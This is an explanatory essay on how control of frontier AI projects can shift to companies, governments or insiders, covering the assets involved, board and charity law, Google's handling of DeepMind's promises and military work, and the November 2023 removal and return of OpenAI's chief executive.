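# Who controls an AI project: corporate and state takeovers of frontier AI development, and the safeguards against them

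## What it means to take over an AI project

A frontier AI project is an organisation, or a unit inside one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. The founders of all three worried about who would control what they built, and tried to settle this in advance. DeepMind's founders got promises from Google when they sold it the company in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, the right to elect directors.

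A takeover of an AI project shifts control to a party that was not meant to have it under the project's own rules. That party may be a company, a government or a group of insiders, and the takeover may be lawful. It can also happen in stages, because a project's several assets can move separately, and some are worth far more alone than others.

### What there is to take

| Asset | What a party can do with it alone | What the party still lacks |
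| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the finished model) | Run, copy and modify today's model on rented computers | The means to build a successor |
| Training code and know-how | Spare a competent team years of trial and error | The team and the computers |
| Computing power | Train or run any model it can get, or refuse capacity to others | A model and people to build one |
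| Data | Refine an existing model or prepare a new one | Everything needed to do the training |
| Staff | Rebuild the methods, within the limits of trade-secret law | Computers and money |
| Contracts with customers, suppliers and governments | Collect revenue, claim services, set conditions on use | The ability to deliver |
| Legal title (shares, patents, copyright) | Appoint managers, sell the company, sue | Any working model, if the people and machines have gone |

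The weights come closest to being useful by themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national AI capability, points out that anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) without the developer's involvement, and that users can train away its safeguards. A thief with the weights of a closed model would pose similar risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a thief would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give developers a reason to be careful.

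Still, stolen weights are easy to overrate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a thief saves only the cost of training, and that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability has fallen about fourfold a year. At that rate, weights that would cost $100 million to reproduce today would cost $25 million next year and about $6 million the year after. The thief must also pay to run the model, which could cost much more than training it if done at the scale of the leading companies. The argument is somewhat weaker if training runs keep growing, because each new set of weights then costs more to replace. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training a frontier model had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

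Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that hardware accounts for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff for a further quarter to half. They put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, a normal working unit in 2026, at three to five billion dollars. Developing a model also takes the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, which they say money alone does not buy. Most of that know-how is held by the people who work there.

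Suppose a project splits in two. Party A leaves with only a copy of the weights, while Party B keeps the staff and data centres but has no copy. A can run today's model once it rents some servers, which is an ordinary purchase. B cannot run that model at all. Within a year, however, B can rewrite the training code, gather data, spend the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier training programme now costs, and have a new model. A still has the old model, perhaps with some adjustments, and no way of making a better one. A is therefore the main concern for someone who fears misuse next month, while B matters more to someone who cares who will lead the field in two years.

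Neither of them needs legal title to do any of this. The original shareholders could still own every patent and the company's name, and have a good claim in court, but have no control over the project.

### Formal control, effective control and custody

Formal control is the legal right to decide, held through ownership, board votes, contract or statute. Effective control is the practical power to decide. A party has it when that party, and no other, can direct the project's staff, computing power, money or weights. Custody is physical or technical possession. A cloud company may have custody of a model's weights because they are stored on its servers, while someone else owns them and a third party decides who may use them.

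In an ordinary firm, the people with the formal right to decide may not be the ones who effectively decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this with a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as management. Both can spend effort finding out which of several possible projects is good. The board learns enough to judge with probability E, and management with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management proposes, as long as their aims overlap enough, because overruling blindly risks a worse outcome. Management therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the board always keeps its full right to overrule. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, management decides 72% of the time, the board decides 20% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither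 knows enough to act.

In the model, subordinates gain power when their superiors have too much to do, when decisions are urgent, and when several owners share the right to intervene. A frontier AI project can easily meet all three conditions. In the basic model, an informed board gets its way, but the directors of an AI project may know exactly what they want and still fail, because the staff can quit or the supplier of computing power can withdraw. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days.

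Competition regulators also have to distinguish influence from control. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision of the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concerns a partnership that gave Microsoft certain rights over OpenAI's work. Microsoft had held "material influence" since its first investment in 2019, as City AM's *CMA clears probe into Microsoft's OpenAI investment* reported, but the CMA did not believe that this had grown into "de facto control". The finding settled whether British merger law applied, but not how often OpenAI's management could realistically have refused Microsoft something it badly wanted.

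### The routes

The least visible kind of takeover happens without any money changing hands, when founders, managers or staff begin to decide matters that the charter gave to a board.

Investors and suppliers gain control through a project's need for cash and computers. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's account of a lawsuit, describes a case outside AI in which two lenders gained control of MPower Financing, which lends to international students, without buying the company. MPower's debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and its attempt to raise equity had failed. The two existing lenders agreed to lend it $28.125 million. In return they got the option to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round. Converting would raise their holding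 from about 25% to about 85%. They also got the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over mergers, new debt, charter changes and the hiring and firing of managers. Frontier AI developers are much larger, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider them commercially fragile too, because they borrow far more than they earn.

A rival can take over an AI project by buying it outright. It can also make a licence-and-hire deal, in which it licenses the technology and hires the key staff. The old company still exists and keeps its legal title, but has few people left to do the work.

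A government can also use its power as a customer, by threatening to stop buying from a company or to shut it out of defence work altogether. It can compel a company by law, through a licence requirement or a statute such as the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. It can also become an owner. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake for US sovereign funds in each leading AI company. How much control a stake brings depends on its terms. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim) mentions both non-voting shares, which would pass profits to citizens without giving the government a say, and golden shares, which would give a government a veto when public safety is at risk.

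Most of this falls well short of traditional nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the seizure of a company as the extreme end of a range of state control. Before that point, what matters is who holds the models, who may release them, who gets access and who has the final say. The essay forecasts that the United States will increase its control in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then adding conditions on training runs and releases, then moving to classified development and government claims on computing capacity. The government would take outright ownership only if all these measures failed or a crisis intervened. Writers on the subject use the term "soft nationalisation" when the state's control grows through contracts, licences, conditions and shareholdings while the company stays mostly in private hands. In China, according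 to the essay, the state already has so many ways to steer private firms that it has less need to seize them.

Theft transfers custody without any right to it. Insiders are the obvious channel, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets, including chip designs and software for training AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Almost a year later, Wiblin called it "entirely possible" in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government was stealing weights from US companies, but this was a suspicion, not a finding. The lack of a public case proves little either way, because copying weights leaves the original in place and a victim may prefer to keep quiet.

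### The safeguards, and what a board owes

Projects protect themselves in three ways. Boards and trusts determine who may make decisions and for whose benefit. Custody rules determine who can access the weights, code and machines, and whether one person or company can move them alone. Audits let outsiders check whether the project has kept its commitments.

Custody rules and audit are the less developed of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult", through access controls and internal compartments, if its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The reviewers gave the pledge 0% for measurable containment thresholds because it contained none. For audit, US companies still rely heavily on voluntary promises. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, recounts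 that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider independent audits and evaluators embedded in the laboratories. No new law had followed his first call for oversight eleven weeks earlier.

Boards have a much older body of law behind them, and what directors owe depends on the legal form of the organisation.

A nonprofit is run for a mission rather than for shareholders. According to California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, directors must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, put the organisation's interest before their own, and ensure that it carries out its charitable purpose. The state's attorney general enforces these duties and must receive 20 days' notice before a nonprofit disposes of substantially all its assets. The attorney general's *Nonprofit Transactions Requiring Notice Or Attorney General Approval*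 also covers conversion into a business.

Delaware law governs many US corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interest. When control of the company is up for sale, the Revlon doctrine narrows their duty further by requiring them to run a process reasonably designed to get the best price available. A board that turned down the highest bidder because it did not trust the bidder with a dangerous technology would be in a weak legal position.

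A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. (California uses the same name for a kind of charity.) The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. The company must report to shareholders on that benefit at least every two years, but outside certification is optional. Directors owe no duty to the public that is supposed to benefit, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

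A lawsuit by shareholders of MPower, a public benefit corporation (PBC), produced the first written ruling on a PBC board's duties when control changes hands. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Revlon, which requires a board selling control to seek the best price for shareholders, does not apply. It also dismissed the case, because the statute protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. So a PBC board may refuse a rich buyer it distrusts. But MPower's directors had approved terms that handed the company to its lenders. PBC status therefore gives a board more discretion both to keep control and to let it go. Since 2020, shareholders have also been able to vote to abandon PBC status without a supermajority.

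### When a takeover is a governance failure

MPower's lenders took control of a company that was running out of cash. That may well have been better for its students than a default, and there are serious arguments that some takeovers of AI projects would be desirable too.

The case for state control starts from the government's dependence on commercial AI models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that defence contractors build operational systems on these models, so a developer's internal disputes or sudden policy changes disrupt the government's own work. On this view, the government wants control over strategic uses and does not need ownership. Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both positions. Its paper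 *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* rejects both "hard" and "soft" nationalisation, arguing that the history of state control over important technologies shows the dangers for competition.

These writers disagree about who should hold power. Procedural rules can't settle that disagreement, but it is still possible to judge how control changed hands. A takeover is a governance failure when the people responsible make the decision outside rules already set by the parties' agreement or by law, or when they give those affected no notice, no reasons and no chance of review. A transfer can meet some of these conditions but not others.

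The MPower deal does fairly well. The lenders' own directors stood aside, three independent directors looked for alternatives, and a court heard the objections, although it never had to decide whether the committee had weighed the public benefit properly. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 does worse. It required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The department had a statute to act under, but as Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the order came without notice or published criteria, and The Cairo Review found no settled mechanism for resolving the disagreement that followed. Immediate danger sometimes justifies acting without notice, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons or a hearing once the emergency has passed.

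## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the promises that came with it

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010. Google did not announce a price. IT Pro's *Google to acquire AI company DeepMind* cited a report of $400 million from the technology site Re/code. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* later gave £400 million, and Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, gave $600 million. A pound bought about $1.65 at the time, so the last two figures are roughly equal, and Re/code's was probably too low.

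According to Hodson, the founders did not have to sell, because they had plenty of cash and a plan to fund their research by designing games. But they wanted Google's money and computers, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind have both without giving up control. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google beat Facebook to the deal. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who was not privy to the details of the negotiations, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board.

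### What Google promised

The public learned of the ethics board through a leak. In January 2016 a reporter asked Hassabis about it, and he replied, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He called it an internal board and said its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still refused to name the members, say what they discussed or confirm that they had ever formally met. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended the silence to The Guardian, arguing that a board concerned with the long term should above all be done well. That is reasonable, but the silence also meant that no outsider would notice if the board stopped working.

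Hassabis said after the sale that its terms also banned any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban had an end date or covered technology that DeepMind developed later with Google's money.

The most far-reaching promise became public five years after the sale. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave the ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created. A second source said that all three founders sat on this board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so the only source for its terms is one anonymous person.

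### The talks about independence

The founders do not seem to have thought this was enough. From about 2015 they negotiated with Google for a separate legal structure, and during the negotiations they saw an early example of what Google could do while DeepMind lacked one.

In February 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. Streams needed patient records from Britain's National Health Service. Suleyman appointed a panel of independent reviewers and wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and news followed within days that it would absorb DeepMind's. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent,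 and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products.

The reviewers had no say in this. One of them, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he feared that the panel was window-dressing. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, though DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged. They could embarrass DeepMind, but that was of little use once Google was making the decisions. Google disbanded the panel in 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

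The talks about independence ended in April 2021. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, one of the founders' proposals was to give DeepMind the same kind of legal structure as a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In Britain a nonprofit is often a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members appoint the directors, and nobody can buy more votes. DeepMind's independence would then have depended on who the members were. Nobody could have removed the founders if they were the only members, and little would have changed if Google chose the members. The Verge does not report how votes would have been divided.

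Google replied that the proposal made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. This was a fair objection, since DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019. In 2017 it billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, only £54 million, about a quarter of what it spent on staff. As a nonprofit, DeepMind would have needed Google to keep paying for research that Google could not direct or be sure of selling, and few other companies could have afforded to take Google's place. DeepMind had sold itself to Google because it needed cash and computers, and it could not leave for the same reason. The Journal reported that a council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would now oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind said it still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

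For years DeepMind had that autonomy in practice. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much, partly because many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could easily have gone to Facebook or Apple. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Google was an owner that mostly approved what an informed management proposed. This changed once AI became central to Google's main business. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive to concentrate on science (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that they feared for the firewall between DeepMind and its parent (*Google's DeepMind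 is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

### The bar on military use

Google's first public argument about military AI was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and had little to do with DeepMind. Google had a contract to work on the programme. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Google decided not to renew it, and in June published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

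These principles covered all of Google, but they were narrower than the condition Hassabis had described. They ruled out weapons but expressly allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Google could therefore sell the armed forces a general-purpose model without breaking its own policy. After the 2023 merger, its best such model was Gemini, which Google DeepMind develops. Because DeepMind's technology is no longer separate from Google's, a bar on using "DeepMind's technology" is hard to apply.

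Some of DeepMind's staff still considered the original promise binding. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter objecting to Google's cloud contracts with militaries. They asked the company to investigate, cut off military users, and create a body to prevent future military use. Google said it was complying with its AI principles.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In a blog post about the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer lists any uses of AI that it refuses.

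In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform powered by Gemini, which had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

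The last step was classified work, which can include mission planning and weapons targeting. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reported that during the negotiations Google proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic surveillance and out of autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. The terms of the signed agreement come from one anonymous source, who spoke to The Information. Reuters relayed that report on 28 April 2026 in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that act without appropriate human oversight, and that it "should not be used for" either. But the agreement gives Google no right to control or veto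 lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

If the report is accurate, the restrictions are closer to a statement of shared intentions than to a prohibition. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the contract does not specify how much human oversight is appropriate. Google would also struggle to find out whether the Pentagon had ignored the clause, because the work is secret.

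Protest had much less effect than in 2018. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reported that more than 700 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is by a former employee who had campaigned inside the company against a deal without restrictions. In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Google did not withdraw. In 2018 it could give up one contract and lose little, but by 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified use, and the Pentagon had just shut Anthropic out of defence work for refusing to accept its "any lawful use" policy.

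### Who could enforce the promises

After the sale, Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and could appoint its directors. Google had made its promises to a company it now controlled, and a subsidiary does not normally sue its parent. The former shareholders might also have objected, but they had been paid and would have struggled to prove a loss. The founders now worked for Google and were waiting for payouts from the sale, which Alphabet had pushed back by two years, according to one of Hodson's sources. They could still resign or complain in public, and Google had good reason to fear both, but this gave them only bargaining power, which shrank as Google's other AI staff and products grew. A stronger arrangement would have given rights to someone outside the company, for example through special shares like those Anthropic later issued to its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

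The reported Review Agreement also applied too late. It gave the ethics board control of AGI, but Google did not need AGI to absorb the health division, build Gemini or sell it to the Pentagon. Each decision made DeepMind less separate, leaving less for the board to take over if AGI ever arrived. Unless the agreement defined AGI very precisely, Google could also keep saying that it had not arrived yet.

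Secrecy made this worse, because nobody can accuse a company of breaking a promise whose text they have never seen. Google's AI principles were public, so it could not drop the weapons pledge without people noticing. But they were only company policy, and no customer, employee or regulator had a right to be consulted before Google changed them. Google explained its decision only after making it. The military contracts are even harder to follow. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

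### The case for Google

A company answerable to shareholders and the law may still be a better steward of powerful AI than the ethics board the founders wanted. Alphabet publishes audited accounts, and courts and regulators can punish it. The board's members were secret and reportedly included the three people it was meant to oversee. They were not elected, and outsiders could not dismiss them. It is also hard to see why such a group should be able to stop an elected government from lawfully using a technology for national defence. Google's spokesperson told Reuters that giving the government access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The company says it still believes nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and the Pentagon says it has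 no interest in either.

This is a strong argument against the board that DeepMind got, but a weaker one for leaving the matter to Alphabet. Other shareholders cannot outvote Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's directors owe their duties to the shareholders, not to the people a military system might harm. The law limits what the Pentagon can do, but it contains few rules written for AI, and courts rarely see classified work.

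In 2019 Google appointed an external council to advise it on AI, including military work, but cancelled it after little more than a week because of controversy over several members, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body with a mostly independent board. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the body's tests before deploying them in the United States. The tests would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, but would not cover what a military customer does with a model after buying it.

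## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Google refused a request from DeepMind's founders for a structure like a nonprofit's, but OpenAI had one from the start. A charity's board controlled the whole enterprise, and its independent directors held no shares in it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

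Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury rejected Musk's claims because he filed them too late, so it made no finding on the board's decision. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had money or reputations at stake, and Musk's lawyers selected many of the public documents.

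### A charity in charge of a company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computers they needed. They created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit kept control. It owned a small company that acted as general partner of the investors' partnership and as manager of the operating company below that, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct every entity below it, however little of the money belonged to its members. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and one of these advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The arrangement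 lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

The cap was generous, allowing the earliest investors to earn up to 100 times their investment. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining", since it was larger than 90% of public companies.

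Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 and supplied the computing power. It had no seat on the board, and the board did not need its consent to change the chief executive. Microsoft could, however, veto "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, because the 2019 agreement required approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft had also obtained OpenAI's know-how, an exclusive licence to sell products based on its technology, and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company.

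### Why the board acted

A board with no staff of its own relies mostly on managers for information. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, two of the independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from Twitter. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In October 2025 testimony, which the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces in part, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. The six who remained were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer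 site Quora.

Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

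Toner testified that the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause (Newsday). McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers, and told the court that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati repeated the substance of her complaint under oath, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

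### From Friday to Tuesday

The board told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that it wanted her as interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time the next day, after a 4–0 vote, it told Altman that he had been removed. Murati had telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its public statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered the board's ability to do its job. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said that he would stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did a few researchers, including the head of research, Jakub Pachocki.

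At first Microsoft appeared to accept the decision. In a statement that evening, it said it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). McCauley testified that the directors meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. It would employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft would have to match the OpenAI employees' pay and the shares they had yet to receive. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that taking on the whole team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The employees had been about to sell some of their existing shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but The Information reported on Saturday that the sale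 was in jeopardy.

Sutskever recalled that the directors spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the merger, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive of the other directors. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that he could not name. Microsoft had a veto over mergers, which was probably one of them.

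Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was now trying to bring him back. Talks on his return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, estimated that founding a new start-up would have set them back more than a year, a delay they would avoid at the Microsoft subsidiary. About 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, and Shear threatened to resign too unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

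On Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the new board. Altman texted names to Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, who rejected some of them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had doubts about Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, whom he thought clever but too mercurial. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other directors. Eight days later OpenAI said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

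### What the board could not hold

The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the affair. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. But the board could not compel anyone to provide the people, computers and money that OpenAI needed.

The staff mattered most. Employees who quit in protest normally give up their unvested shares, so most protesters stay. Microsoft's offer removed most of that cost. A planned share sale, now at risk, gave staff another reason to want Altman back. As more colleagues signed the letter, staying looked worse, because it meant working for a half-empty company whose shares might be worth little. It is unknown whether 95% of staff would have left, since signing carried little risk and many may have hoped the threat would be enough. But to hold out,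 the board would have had to risk the company on the chance that enough of them would stay.

OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud and relied on its investment, and any new chief executive would soon have needed billions of dollars more. This dependence was already shaping the company's work in 2022. According to notes Murati took at the time, the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify its next investment.

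Microsoft also had reasons to be afraid. Nadella testified that it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by diverting scarce computers from its own AI teams (GeekWire). The worst outcome for him was OpenAI's staff leaving for competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band", he told the jury (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). Yet he could wait longer than the board could, because Microsoft already had a licence to the technology and the machines to run it, and lacked only the people. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have kept the legal title and the charter but few employees. Other companies have since completed deals of this kind with smaller developers.

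That weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. In principle she could have been right, because a charity for the benefit of humanity has no duty to preserve a company that is doing harm. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think these qualified. The board, however, could not have stopped the work in November 2023, because the staff were free to move to Microsoft. The researchers would have gone on building the same systems there, under directors with no charitable mission.

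### Capture, correction or a check by the staff

Aprill and colleagues come close to saying that commercial interests captured the nonprofit. They argue that Altman had gathered so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge, and that the staff letter would have meant more from people who could not expect to profit from a valuation of $80–90 billion. The text messages, which came out after they wrote, strengthen their case. In them, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because both companies compete with Microsoft in AI. That is a reasonable concern for a business partner, but an odd test for a charity's directors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience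 of those they replaced.

However, Microsoft neither planned the crisis nor got everything it might have wanted from it. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board was free to ignore them. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts, D'Angelo stayed on it, and Microsoft still had no vote. Accounts also differ on how hard Nadella pushed. According to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*, McCauley thought Nadella seemed to want the old leadership back, but he denied demanding it.

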